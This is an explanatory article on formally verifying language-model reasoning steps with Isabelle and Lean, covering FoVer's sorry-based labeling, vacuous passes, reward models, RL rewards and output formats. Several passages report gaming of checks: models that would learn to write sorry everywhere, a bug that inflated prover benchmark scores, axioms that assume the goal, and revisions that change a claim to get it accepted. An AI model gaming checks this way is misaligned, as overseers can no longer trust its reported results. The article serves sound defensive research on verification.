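Only step 4 has a real justification, so the run succeeds exactly when `simp` can prove step 4. The assumptions make the grandparents' gift 30, so the claim reduces to 30 = 20 and the run ends in an error. FoVer therefore labels step 4 as incorrect. In the next run, step 4 gets a `sorry` and step 5 gets its justification back, and this repeats for each step until all nine have a label. The later steps need `sorry` too, because otherwise a mistake in step 8 would cause an error in the run for step 4.

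Before these runs, Kamoi and colleagues put `sorry` on every step at once, which filters out proofs with invalid syntax.

### What `sorry` does inside Isabelle

*The Isabelle/Isar Reference Manual* (Wenzel, 2025) calls `sorry` a fake proof. Isabelle still requires the claim to have valid syntax and matching types, but then turns it into a theorem without looking for a proof. It does this through an oracle, a deliberate exception to the rule that theorems come only from the kernel's inference rules. Oracles are meant to let people use the results of outside programs, such as model checkers, that Isabelle doesn't verify itself.

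When a theorem's derivation uses an oracle, Isabelle records it, and the record carries over to every theorem that depends on that one. The command `thm_oracles` lists every oracle a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The related keyword `oops` would not work for testing steps, because it produces no theorem for later steps to use.

A finished proof must not contain `sorry`, because `sorry` can "prove" anything, including 0 = 1. Isabelle accepts it only during interactive work or when the user has turned on the `quick_and_dirty` option. A batch build, which checks whole files from scratch, treats `sorry` as an error by default (Ren and Li, 2026, *Isabelle Pool Server*).

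The fake proofs do no harm in FoVer because each run is only a test and nobody keeps the resulting theorem. Getting a real theorem from a solution whose steps all pass would require running the proof again with every justification in place.

### What a pass means when an earlier step is false

Each run takes the earlier claims as true. If one of them is false and contradicts the theorem's assumptions, Isabelle can prove any later claim in a run that includes both.

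Suppose one line of a solution puts Betty's savings at 60 dollars instead of 50, and the next line puts the amount she still needs at 1,000 dollars. The table below is an illustration worked out from the rules in the Isar manual, not a result from FoVer.

| Line after the false claim `betty_savings = 60` | Facts that `simp` receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `then have "additional_needed = 1000" using assms by simp` | The false claim and the assumptions | Passes |
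| `have "additional_needed = 1000" using assms by simp` | The assumptions | Fails |
| `then have "additional_needed = 1000" by simp` | The false claim | Fails |

According to Wenzel, `simp` inserts all the facts supplied by `then` and `using` into the goal as premises, and uses them to simplify each other and the conclusion. In the first row, Betty has half of 100 dollars by assumption, so the false claim, now a premise, simplifies to 50 = 60, which is `False`. Isabelle counts a goal with `False` among its premises as proved, whatever its conclusion.

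In the second row, `simp` does not use the 60. It is still in the context, but `simp` ignores earlier facts unless the line passes them in. The assumptions give 5 dollars as the amount needed, and 5 = 1000 is false. The third row has no contradiction because the assumptions are missing, but without them `simp` also cannot calculate the amount. Leaving out `then` gives less protection if Sledgehammer is used for the proof, since it searches the available facts itself and may find the contradiction anyway.

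Word problems are especially prone to these empty passes because their assumptions usually fix the value of every quantity, so any wrong number contradicts them. Most steps in the examples that Kamoi and colleagues print also have the form in the first row, with both `then` and `using assms by simp`. A step right after a wrong number can therefore pass no matter what it claims.

We can use the same rules to predict how FoVer would label two faulty solutions to Betty's problem. In one, the mistakes cancel out. In the other, the solver writes 20 for the grandparents' gift, then calculates correctly from it and gets a final answer of 15 dollars.

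| Step | Mistakes cancel | Verdict | Mistake carried forward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Grandparents' gift | 20 | Fails | 20 | Fails |
| 5. Both gifts together | 45 | Passes | 35 | Passes |
| 6. Total savings | 95 | Passes | 85 | Passes |
| 7. Amount needed, as an equation | Price minus total | Passes | Price minus total | Passes |
| 8. Amount needed | 5 | Passes | 15 | Fails |

A teacher would find two mistakes in the first solution, the 20 and the sum of 15 and 20, but Isabelle detects only the first. The formal version of step 5 states only that the two gifts total 45 dollars, which is true under the assumptions even though the solver added incorrectly.

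In the second solution, a teacher would mark only step 4 as wrong, because 100 − 85 is 15. Isabelle also rejects step 8, because `then` passes it only the previous line, the true equation in step 7. Without the false total of 85, `simp` calculates the true amount, 5 dollars, from the assumptions.

The labels are thus most trustworthy up to the first failure. Every claim before it has passed, so the context contains no false claims, provided that the theorem's own assumptions are consistent. After the first failure, a step may pass only because its context is contradictory, or fail only because it relied on an earlier wrong number. Zhou and colleagues' filter for contradictory theorems could help identify such passes. If a step still passes when `False` replaces its claim, its facts contradict each other, and the original pass is not evidence for the claim.

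Testing steps separately can also miss a temporary assumption that the solution never discharges, as Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge.

### The cost of a label

Isabelle takes about 3 seconds per step. Kamoi and colleagues ran 40 Isabelle processes in parallel on ordinary server processors, without graphics cards. At that speed, 20,000 steps take about 17 hours in one process or 25 minutes in 40. The solver Z3, which they used for logic problems, processed all of its data in less than 10 minutes in a single process.

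Estimating step labels from final answers, often called Monte Carlo labeling, takes 72 language-model calls for a nine-step solution with eight completions per step. Even then, if the model's true chance of reaching the answer from some step is 50%, the estimate for that step has a standard error of √(0.5 · 0.5 / 8), or about 18 percentage points. More completions would reduce this error, but a correct step in a very hard problem would still get a low score because the model rarely finishes it.

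Human labels avoid these problems but cost much more. Kamoi and colleagues also discuss two cheaper substitutes. Inserting mistakes into correct solutions produces errors unlike those that models make. If a stronger model labels the steps instead, the new reward model mostly learns to copy that model's judgment.

FoVer's labels are described as accurate, in contrast to the noisy labels from the other methods. They are accurate in that every step that passes has a proof in Isabelle. But they are sometimes wrong about whether a step is good reasoning, either because the context is false or because `simp` fails to prove a true step.

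### Training on FoVer's labels

The resulting dataset, FoVer-40K, contains 40,000 labeled steps, half of them errors. Isabelle labeled 20,000 steps from formal proofs that Qwen 2.5 7B wrote for grade-school word problems. Z3 labeled the other 20,000, which Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B wrote for symbolic logic problems.

One of the Isabelle examples shows that the labels cover only the deductions, not whether the assumptions make sense. The theorem concerns the ages of Jorge and Simon, and the model that translated the problem produced a strange assumption, that Simon's age in 2010 is his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005). The solution finds that Simon is now 57 and substitutes this into the formula. Isabelle labels this step "correct". The next step simplifies the expression to 57 + 83, and Isabelle labels it "incorrect". With natural numbers, 2010 − 2022 is 0, so the right value under the assumption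 is 57 + 2005, an age of 2,062.

Kamoi and colleagues used the data to turn Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B into process reward models. The model reads the problem and the solution up to some step, then predicts the word "correct" or "incorrect". The step's score *r* is the probability of "correct" when the model has to choose between the two words. If *y* is 1 for a step that passed and 0 for one that failed, training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss:

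L = −[y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r)]

The training steps are in formal notation, but the reward models are meant to judge solutions in English. The first test was best-of-7 selection. A language model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and the reward model scored every step. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the solution with the highest score was chosen. The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer, averaged over each group of benchmarks. "Before" means the same model without training on FoVer-40K.

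| Benchmarks | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (2) | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics (4) | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (2) | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Mixed knowledge questions without mathematics (1) | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Schedules, tracking objects and sorting words (3) | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

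Training improved results on 10 of the 12 benchmarks for Llama and 9 for Qwen, though many of the differences are small. The largest gains are for Llama on tasks that look nothing like the training data. In one scheduling problem, one step of a solution used a time slot when the person was at work. The untrained Llama gave this step a score of 0.94, and the trained one gave it 0.06.

The second test, ProcessBench, measures error detection directly. It consists of solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first wrong step, and Kamoi and colleagues used the steps up to that point. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. Training raised AUROC from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. The gains extend to olympiad problems, which are much harder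 than the word problems in the training data.

These gains are much larger than the one or two points in best-of-7 selection on mathematics. That isn't surprising, since a better judge of steps can improve selection only when some of the seven solutions are right and others are wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama on each half of the data separately and found that either half helps on its own. Llama's average score on five benchmarks was 75.3% without this training, 79.4% with only the logic data, 80.4% with only the Isabelle data, and 80.8% with both.

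FoVer's reward models also did about as well as existing ones trained on human or Monte Carlo labels. But that comparison covers only the tasks outside logic and mathematics, and most of the existing models had trained on mathematics, so it doesn't show that prover labels are better than human labels for judging mathematical steps.

Training on formal labels also made the Llama model give a lower score to a harmless rounding step. A solution to a problem about inequalities rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which didn't affect the answer because the unknown was a whole number. The model gave this step a score of 1.00 before training and 0.68 after. The benefit of training may also be smaller for stronger models. For the newer Qwen 3 4B, the average on the same five benchmarks rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%, and the score on grade-school word problems fell.

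### Using the verdicts directly as rewards

A process reward model learns to imitate the prover, which is useful for reasoning in English that the prover can't check. If a model writes formal proofs, its training can use the prover's results directly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) tries this with Lean instead of Isabelle. Its steps are tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof. Lean reports where each error occurs in the proof, so a single run shows which tactics failed and there is no need to isolate them with `sorry`.

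In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward for formal proofs is 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 if it fails. Kim and Yun added a score φ for each tactic:

- φ = 1 for every tactic in a proof that passes
- φ = −0.05 for the tactics before the first error in a proof that fails
- φ = −0.1 for the first failing tactic and everything after it

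One approach is to treat everything after the first error as wrong, because the model wrote it as the continuation of an invalid proof. This avoids the vacuous passes that can follow a false step in FoVer, but it also penalizes later tactics that may be sound.

The model makes several attempts at each theorem. If *m* is the share that pass, a tactic contributes φ − m to training. With two passes in eight attempts, *m* is 0.25, and the contributions are 0.75 for tactics in successful proofs, −0.30 for tactics before an error, and −0.35 for tactics from the error onward. So a sound tactic in a failed proof is still penalized, only slightly less than a faulty one. If all eight attempts fail, the usual reward is the same for all of them, but the tactic scores still differ.

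Kim and Yun add this contribution only at the first token of each tactic, which normally names the method and so determines what comes next. Spreading it over the whole tactic worked less well.

The table shows results for STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion parameters, on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 or 64 attempts passes. In the last column, every tactic in a failed proof gets the same penalty.

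| Problems solved | Before training | Whole-proof reward only | With tactic scores | Equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 32 attempts | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| miniF2F, 64 attempts | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| ProofNet, 32 attempts | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% | 17.6% |
| ProofNet, 64 attempts | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 18.1% |

Kim and Yun conclude that tactic-level rewards usually beat whole-proof rewards, and the results support this. It is less clear that the step verdicts are the reason. With equal penalties (last column), the scores depend only on whether the whole proof passed, not on which tactic failed, yet this version does about as well as the full method on miniF2F. Much of the gain there may come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, the full method is about one point better than equal penalties, which is some evidence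 that the verdicts help. All these differences are small, and one point on miniF2F is only two or three problems.

Tactic scores did not work well alone. Without the whole-proof reward, the model improved quickly and then leveled off, perhaps because a valid tactic does not always bring the proof closer to its goal.

### Interfaces that report after every step

Training of this kind needs a prover that can do thousands of checks per hour. Isabelle's editors are designed for individual users, and its built-in server checks whole files and has no command for checking a single step. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) names the lack of a suitable interface as one of two main obstacles to machine learning with Isabelle, and provides an interface that can run on a cluster.

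Most such interfaces are read-eval-print loops, or REPLs. A program sends one Isar command, and Isabelle executes it and returns the result and the remaining goals. PISA is an early example that many projects have used. The REPL in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) works with newer Isabelle versions, enforces strict time limits, and can copy a proof state and return to it later, so a program can try several next steps from the same point. The prover in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) searches this way, with a language model proposing commands and Isabelle testing each one.

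Restoring a saved state is much faster than replaying the file from the start. Ren and Li built a service that keeps a pool of Isabelle sessions running, and compared the two at 200 points in Isabelle's analysis library. Restoring typically took 4 milliseconds. Replaying the file up to the same point took about 8 seconds near the beginning and 91 seconds near the end. Running 32 sessions at once, the service checked 3,181 blocks of proof text per minute.

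A service like this could also do FoVer's job in a single pass. The program would submit each step with its real justification. If the step failed, the session would return to the previous state, and the program would submit the same claim with `sorry` and move on. Betty's solution with one failing step would take ten short submissions instead of nine runs of the whole proof.

Such a service must also stop steps that run forever. The Isar manual gives an example in which one assumption makes `simp` loop forever, and a language model could easily write something similar. Ren and Li submitted 100 steps designed to loop. Twelve failed immediately, and the service cut off the other 88 at their time limit and restored the session.

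The most important requirement for training is that an unfinished proof never counts as a success. A model rewarded for `sorry` would quickly learn to write it everywhere. Ren and Li recount that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for Lean, traced inflated scores in published benchmark results to a bug that kept Lean from reporting `sorry`.

Their own service reports separately whether any command failed, whether a proof is still open, and whether the text used `sorry`. They tested these reports by damaging 200 proofs from the library in three ways: replacing the proof with `sorry`, deleting its last step, or misnaming a fact it used. The service never reported a damaged proof as complete when a batch build rejected it. It also refuses commands that add new axioms, since a model could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove.

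Other researchers use the states that Isabelle records between steps as well as its verdicts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, worked on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a very large correctness proof in Isabelle. They took about 200,000 steps from existing proofs, each with the goals before and after it, and had a language model explain each one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these explanations wrote whole proofs without querying Isabelle along the way, because constant queries are slow in a project of this size. Isabelle accepted its proofs for 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of 340 theorems.

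## What must a model's output look like before Isabelle can check it?

Isabelle can only check steps that it can parse. The argument must be split into separate claims in a workable order, and the formal text must follow the rules of Isar and higher-order logic. Most violations hardly bother a human reader, but any of them can stop Isabelle before it checks the mathematics.

### The argument

Each step in the model's output should make a single claim, because Isabelle accepts or rejects each `have` line as a whole. If one line claims both that the gifts come to 45 dollars and that Betty has 90 dollars in all, and the check fails, the result doesn't show which half is wrong. The steps must also be in order, since a line can use only facts that appear above it. Sentences that make no claim give Isabelle nothing to check.

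| Demand | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per step | "The gifts come to 45 dollars and Betty has 95 in all." | "The gifts come to 45 dollars." "Betty has 95 dollars in all." |
| Facts before their use | "n² is divisible by 4. This is because n is even." | "n is even." "So n² is divisible by 4." |
| No remarks to the reader | "Let's simplify the left side." | Leave the sentence out |
| Chains of equations split up | "3(x + 2) − x = 3x + 6 − x = 2x + 6." | "3(x + 2) − x = 3x + 6 − x." "3x + 6 − x = 2x + 6." |

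Edits of this kind doubled the share of fully verified solutions in the StepProof rewriting experiment.

Chains of equations or inequalities need splitting into separate statements. Isabelle groups equals signs from the left, so a = b = c becomes (a = b) = c, which compares the truth value of "a = b" with c. If c is a number, the types don't match and Isabelle rejects the formula. A chain of inequalities such as a < b < c doesn't parse.

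A program can do some of the splitting. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of single proof steps, splits a = b = c into the three claims a = b, b = c and a = c, and splits "P and Q" into the separate claims P and Q. Splitting doesn't prove any of these claims, but it allows each one to get its own verdict.

### The Isar text

An Isabelle file combines an outer language of commands, such as `have` and `qed`, with an inner language of formulas, written between quotation marks. Models often mix the two up or use textbook notation in the formulas.

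| Demand | Wrong | Right | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas in quotation marks | `have x + 1 = 6` | `have "x + 1 = 6"` | Isabelle takes only `x` as the claim and can't parse the rest |
| Legal symbols | `"2 × x = 10"` | `"2 * x = 10"` | The formula doesn't parse, or its types don't fit |
| Written-out multiplication | `"14u = 28"` | `"14 * u = 28"` | Isabelle treats 14 as a function applied to u |
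| Declared types | `assumes "x = 5"` | `assumes "(x::nat) = 5"` | Isabelle accepts the text but can't calculate with x |
| Named facts | `have "x = 5"`, later `using h1` | `have h1: "x = 5"`, later `using h1` | No fact called `h1` exists |
| A closing `show` and `qed` | `have "x = 5"`, then `qed` | `show "x = 5"`, then `qed` | The theorem's goal is still open at `qed` |

Wenzel's Isar manual makes an exception to the first rule for single names, which is why `show ?thesis` needs no quotation marks.

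A missing type is the hardest of these mistakes to notice, because the text is still valid Isabelle. Isabelle gives x the most general type that fits, and the ordinary laws of arithmetic don't hold for every type this covers. `simp` then can't prove that x − 3 is 2, and the failure looks like a mathematical error.

The dash in `proof -` also matters more than it seems to. Take this proof, which lacks it:

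```
theorem
  assumes "(x::nat) = 3" and "(y::nat) = 4"
  shows "x + y = 7 ∧ x * y = 12"
proof
  show ?thesis using assms by simp
qed
```

According to the manual, a bare `proof` first applies a standard rule to the goal. Here the rule splits the goal into x + y = 7 and x · y = 12. `?thesis` still stands for the original "and" statement, which matches neither part, so Isabelle rejects the `show` line even though the claim is true. With `proof -`, the goal stays whole and the proof passes. A bare `proof` works when the author writes a separate `show` for each part.

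### FoVer's format filter

Kamoi and colleagues run each proof once with `sorry` on every step before they label any steps. Isabelle then accepts each step without a proof, so any error must come from the syntax, the types or the structure of the text.

One of their examples concerns Weng, who earns 12 dollars an hour for babysitting and worked for 50 minutes. With shorter variable names, the first two steps of the solution look like this:

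```
have "wage / 60 = 0.20"
  sorry   (* pay per minute *)
then have "minutes × (wage / 60) = 10"
  sorry   (* pay for the whole job *)
```

Isabelle stops at the second step with an "inner syntax error" because × is not its sign for multiplication. The filter then discards the whole solution, even though the reasoning is correct (12 divided by 60 is 0.20, and 50 times 0.20 is 10).

Isabelle uses the symbol × for the Cartesian product of two sets, which is the set of all pairs with one member from each. Even if Isabelle had read the × correctly, it would have reported a type error, because minutes and wages are not sets. The printed error message shows a question mark in place of the symbol, which suggests that the character did not reach Isabelle intact.

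In the printed examples, `sorry` replaces the entire justification, including the part after `using`, so the filter can't detect when a step cites a fact that doesn't exist. The later run on that step ends in an error, and FoVer would then label the step "incorrect" even if its claim is true. Such cases are probably rare in this dataset, because most of the printed steps cite only `assms`.

### Which solutions drop out

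When a proof fails the filter, FoVer has the model write new ones until one has a valid format. This affects which solutions end up in the data. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a valid format with probability v, independently of the others, and that the model gets at most k attempts. The problem stays in the dataset with probability

1 − (1 − v)ᵏ

With five attempts, a problem with v = 0.8 has a 99.97% chance of staying in the dataset, while one with v = 0.05 has only a 23% chance. Problems that are hard to write in Isar are likely to be harder in other ways, so the dataset leans toward easy ones.

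Unlimited attempts would keep every problem but could still skew which kinds of solutions are kept. A model might usually try a proof by cases and get the syntax wrong, but occasionally try a direct calculation and get the syntax right. Only the calculation would reach the dataset, along with the kinds of mistakes that people and models make in calculations. A reward model trained on this data would get few labeled examples of faulty proofs by cases.

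Kamoi and colleagues don't report how often the filter rejected a proof, so we don't know how large this effect is. They acknowledge that valid formats get harder to produce as problems get more complex, and they chose grade-school word problems partly to keep the checking simple. In the logic half of the data, they fit the format by removing problems whose derivations introduce temporary assumptions and by prompting the models not to write proofs by contradiction, which are a standard form of argument.

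A pass rate also depends on which solutions are selected. If 60 of 100 solutions have a valid format and 54 of those pass, the rate is 90% of the valid solutions but 54% of all solutions. The higher rate leaves out invalid solutions, so it is a poor measure of a model that often produces them.

### Prompts that spell out the format

Researchers can give the model stricter instructions and let it correct its mistakes instead of discarding bad output. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) does this in Lean for mathematics and in Isabelle for arguments in everyday language. A typical Isabelle problem has a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation that links them. In one example, the premise is "Javelin competition" and the hypothesis is that there is a competition. The model must write an Isabelle file with the premise as an assumption, the explanation as an axiom and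 the hypothesis as the theorem's conclusion.

The prompt sets three rules for the text of the file:

- Logical symbols must appear as escapes in plain ASCII characters, such as `\<and>` for ∧, `\<forall>` for ∀ and `\<longrightarrow>` for →. The prompt explains that the ordinary Unicode symbols won't parse on the installed version of Isabelle.
- The proof must consist of exactly the word `sorry`. The prompt forbids `by`, `oops` and any longer proof.
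- The name after the keyword `theory` must be the one given in the prompt, because Isabelle requires it to match the name of the file.

Isabelle's files normally store symbols as escapes such as `\<and>` and `\<forall>`, which its editor displays as ∧ and ∀. A model that learned from the displayed version may produce text that looks right on screen but fails in an automatic run.

After each draft, the model received Isabelle's errors and a second language model's objections, and could revise the file up to five times. On 100 problems from the e-SNLI dataset, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final files, averaged over three runs. When Xu and colleagues removed the syntax-error check from the loop, the rate fell to 88.3%. A simpler method that returned Isabelle's raw errors to the model had about the same acceptance rate as the full loop. It averaged 1.5 model calls per problem, so most drafts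 needed at most one correction.

These rates measure only form, since a file whose proof is `sorry` proves nothing. They also don't measure whether the text means what it should. Only 63.3% of the files were both accepted by Isabelle and rated faithful to the problem by a model.

Complete proofs are harder to get into a form Isabelle can check. *IsabeLLM* (2026), on a tool for proofs about consensus algorithms, calls correct syntax the most challenging part of automating them. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) uses a model to repair syntax errors before Sledgehammer runs. It also reports that repeated attempts at the same theory can come out valid, invalid or with a syntax error, so it takes a majority vote. Time limits could explain a change from valid to invalid. Syntax errors may appear in only some attempts because a language model writes the proof sketches.

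Recent systems can overcome these difficulties if they have continuous access to Isabelle. The agents in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) get a written guide to good Isar style and can edit files, look up facts and run Sledgehammer. In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), a language model formalized the general topology in a standard textbook, 806 results in all, and people wrote none of the code. The model first wrote proof skeletons with `sorry` placeholders, then replaced every placeholder with a real proof.

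For such systems, producing valid Isar mainly takes time and computation. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models behind FoVer and StepProof had much more trouble with it. But formalizing a textbook also allows more freedom than checking a solution, because the model can prove a theorem another way if its first attempt fails, whereas a step checker has to preserve the solver's own claims, including the wrong ones.

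### A looser language that a program makes precise

Another approach is to let the model write something close to textbook English and have a program work out the exact meaning. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (Hui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sequence xₙ = aⁿ⁺¹ with 0 < a < 1, which goes to 0 as n goes to infinity. A mathematician can write this in one line, but the Lean version has to show that such an a exists, define the sequence as a function and express the limit in the library's terms.

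Relaxed Natural Formal Language (Relaxed NFL) has a fixed grammar that a program can parse, but its formulas may be ambiguous. The model learns it from a prompt with the full grammar and 16 examples, or through fine-tuning. A program then converts the model's output into Core NFL, which has only four constructs, each with an exact meaning.

Xie and colleagues use the same two languages to build their benchmark. In the table, Γ is the context and G is the current goal.

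| Relaxed NFL | Core NFL | What needs a proof | What changes afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Have P` | Forward | Γ ⊢ P | P joins the context |
| `It suffices to prove P` | Backward | Γ, P ⊢ G | P becomes the goal |
| `We prove that P { … }` | Subgoal | P, by the steps in braces | P joins the context |
| End of the proof | QED | Γ ⊢ G | The proof is finished |

`Have P` creates the same proof obligation as Isar's `have`. `It suffices to prove P` lets the model argue backward from the goal, as people often do, without first rewriting the argument in forward order. `Assume P { … }` allows conditional arguments by letting the model assume P within the braces.

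The model can leave out several things that Isabelle would demand:

- **The meaning of a symbol.** |x| may be the absolute value of a number or the size of a set. The program looks for evidence in the text, such as an earlier remark that x is a real number. If several readings remain, a language model picks one from a list.
- **The scope of a variable.** A step may say f(x) = f(−x) without saying that this holds for every real x. A language model marks the intended scope, and a program checks that every free variable has one and that nothing else in the proof has changed.
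- **The set of solutions.** For a task such as "find all x with property P", a language model proposes a set S from the written solution. The proof must then show that x is in S exactly when x has property P.

If the model guesses the wrong set of solutions, the final claim is false and no proof of it should exist, so the proof attempt should fail and reveal the mistake. If it guesses the wrong reading of a symbol or the wrong scope, the result can be a different claim that is true and provable, so the mistake can go unnoticed. Limiting the model to a list of readings makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee that the result keeps the original meaning. The conversion program, which is outside the proof assistant's kernel, can also have bugs.

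In practice, the looser language covers less mathematics than Isar because each field needs its own conversion rules. Hui and colleagues designed their rules around a single collection of problems in mathematical analysis. They prove the resulting claims in their own proof language, and Xie and colleagues also provide versions in Lean. Neither project uses Isabelle, but each claim has the form Γ ⊢ P, so a similar program could write the claims as Isar `have` lines.

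### Steps as structured records

A still simpler format asks the model for no proof text at all. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, have it reason in English and then list its steps as records in JSON, a common data format. If h1 is the premise A and h2 is "if A then B", the step that derives B looks like this:

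```
{ "id": "s1",
  "dependencies": ["h1", "h2"],
  "conclusion": "B",
  "rule": "Modus Ponens" }
```

A program turns each record into a small problem for Lean or for an automatic prover such as Z3, which tests whether the conclusion follows from the listed dependencies. The model has to write the conclusion as a formula but can leave the proof to the prover. Each step may have at most four dependencies, which keeps the steps small.

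The records also determine which facts are in Γ, so a step that cites the wrong premise fails even if another premise would have justified it.

However, the records restate the reasoning in the English text and may omit some of its steps. Chen and colleagues point out that verifying every record therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is sound. The format also has no field for a temporary assumption, so a model has to rewrite a proof by contradiction or by cases as a series of "if … then" statements.

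### How the format affects the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of training a model on different formats. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on a set of logic puzzles called ProverQA. With the JSON format, the reward was 1 for a correct answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a correct answer with at least one unverified step, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for an invalid format, so invalid output counted against the model instead of being dropped from the data.

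They compared this with two other versions. One wrote Lean proofs directly, under the same reward scheme, and the other was rewarded for its final answers and general layout. "Sound" in the table means the answer was correct and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, found no error in the reasoning. The "extra" puzzles are harder than any in the training data.

| Share of puzzles | Answer reward | Direct Lean | JSON records |
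|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: correct answer | 91.3% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Hard: sound | 22.0% | 33.1% | 76.1% |
| Extra: correct answer | 87.0% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| Extra: sound | 11.9% | 10.5% | 56.1% |

The JSON format and direct Lean led to nearly the same accuracy on the hard puzzles, but JSON produced more than twice the share of sound solutions. This is probably because the model could seldom earn the full reward in Lean, doing so on only 13.8% of the hard puzzles and 4.4% of the extra ones. When its Lean code did compile, the proof was typically a single call to an automatic method that bore little relation to the English reasoning. Chen and colleagues write that direct Lean lowered both accuracy and soundness relative to the answer reward, but in their figures both measures fell only on the extra puzzles and rose on the hard ones.

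The gain over the answer reward is harder to explain, because the format and the reward changed together. A model trained to write JSON records but rewarded only for its answers would show how much the format contributes by itself. The soundness figures also depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found them accurate for the answer-reward model but slightly too strict for the JSON model, so the measured gain is, if anything, too small.

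The same training worked on another kind of puzzle, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. With eight characters, the sound share rose from 47.9% with the answer reward to 80.9% with the JSON format. But both kinds of puzzle use only elementary logic, and ProverQA supplies its premises as ready-made formulas. The model never had to decide how to formalize a word problem, which is a large part of the difficulty in mathematics.

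A light format seems better for small models when the problems are simple enough for an automatic prover to fill in the proofs. Longer mathematical arguments also need temporary assumptions, quantifiers with a clear scope, and definitions from a library. Isar can express all of these, and Isabelle can check it without a conversion program. However, a model that has to produce valid text may change the claim to get it accepted. Xu and colleagues traced new errors of meaning in the revisions that their system kept, across two datasets in Isabelle and two in Lean. By their model judge's count, 51.0% of these errors came from revisions meant to fix types, 22.4% from revisions meant to fix syntax, and the rest from attempts to close gaps in the reasoning.

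## What does it mean when a step fails to check?

A step passes when Isabelle has a proof of the formal claim, so a failure shows only that the attempt to prove it didn't succeed. A failure has at least five possible causes, and only one of them, a wrong step, is a mistake in the model's reasoning.

| Cause | Example | Why the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The step is wrong | "x² = 9, so x = 3" | x could also be −3, so no proof exists |
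| The translation is wrong | A shirt costs 14.40 dollars at 60% off, so it used to cost 36 dollars. The translator makes the sale price 60% of the old price. | Under that assumption the old price is 24 dollars |
| The proof method or time limit is too weak | "2xy ≤ x² + y² for all real x and y" | The claim follows from (x − y)² ≥ 0, but `simp` doesn't bring in that square by itself |
| A library result is missing | "By Pick's theorem, the polygon has area 12" | The loaded libraries lack the theorem, and a short search won't prove it from scratch |
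| The sentence makes no claim | "I can try some values of k and see what they imply for n" | There is nothing to prove |

The shirt problem and the remark about k appear in *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own translation of the shirt problem is correct.

### True steps labeled as errors

FoVer has only two labels, so a true step that `simp` can't prove is labeled an error. Kamoi and colleagues don't report how often this happened. It was probably rare in their data, because `simp` is good at the arithmetic in grade-school word problems.

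Even a low failure rate can spoil many labels, because most steps are correct. Suppose that a share e of all steps are wrong and always fail, and that `simp` also fails on a share f of the correct steps. The share of "incorrect" labels that are mistaken is then:

f(1 − e) / (f(1 − e) + e)

If 10% of the steps are wrong and `simp` fails on 5% of the correct ones, 31% of the steps labeled "incorrect" are correct. Balancing the number of steps with each label, as in FoVer-40K, doesn't change this share.

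FoVer handles sentences without a claim differently, instructing the reward model to count a general remark or transition as "correct". In one training example, the opening sentence says that the solution will start from the beginning and proceed logically, and its label is "correct". No proof can support that label, but it keeps the reward model from treating harmless remarks as errors.

### Trying to prove the opposite

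Using a stronger prover lowers f. Sledgehammer, for example, will prove many claims that `simp` can't. But a step that Sledgehammer fails to prove may still be true.

To show that a step is wrong, we need positive evidence. In *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the instructions for a language model that writes Lean proofs call "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy. The model may claim a disproof only if it has a counterexample that Lean can check or a proof of the negation.

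The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its assumptions. Take the step from x² = 9 to x = 3. We can't prove x ≠ 3 from x² = 9, because x may well be 3. What we can prove is

¬(∀x. x² = 9 → x = 3)

which says that x = 3 doesn't follow for every x with x² = 9. The number −3 proves it. This form also gives the right result when the context contradicts itself. Both P and "not P" follow from a contradictory context, but the negation of the whole statement can't be proved, since no case satisfies the assumptions.

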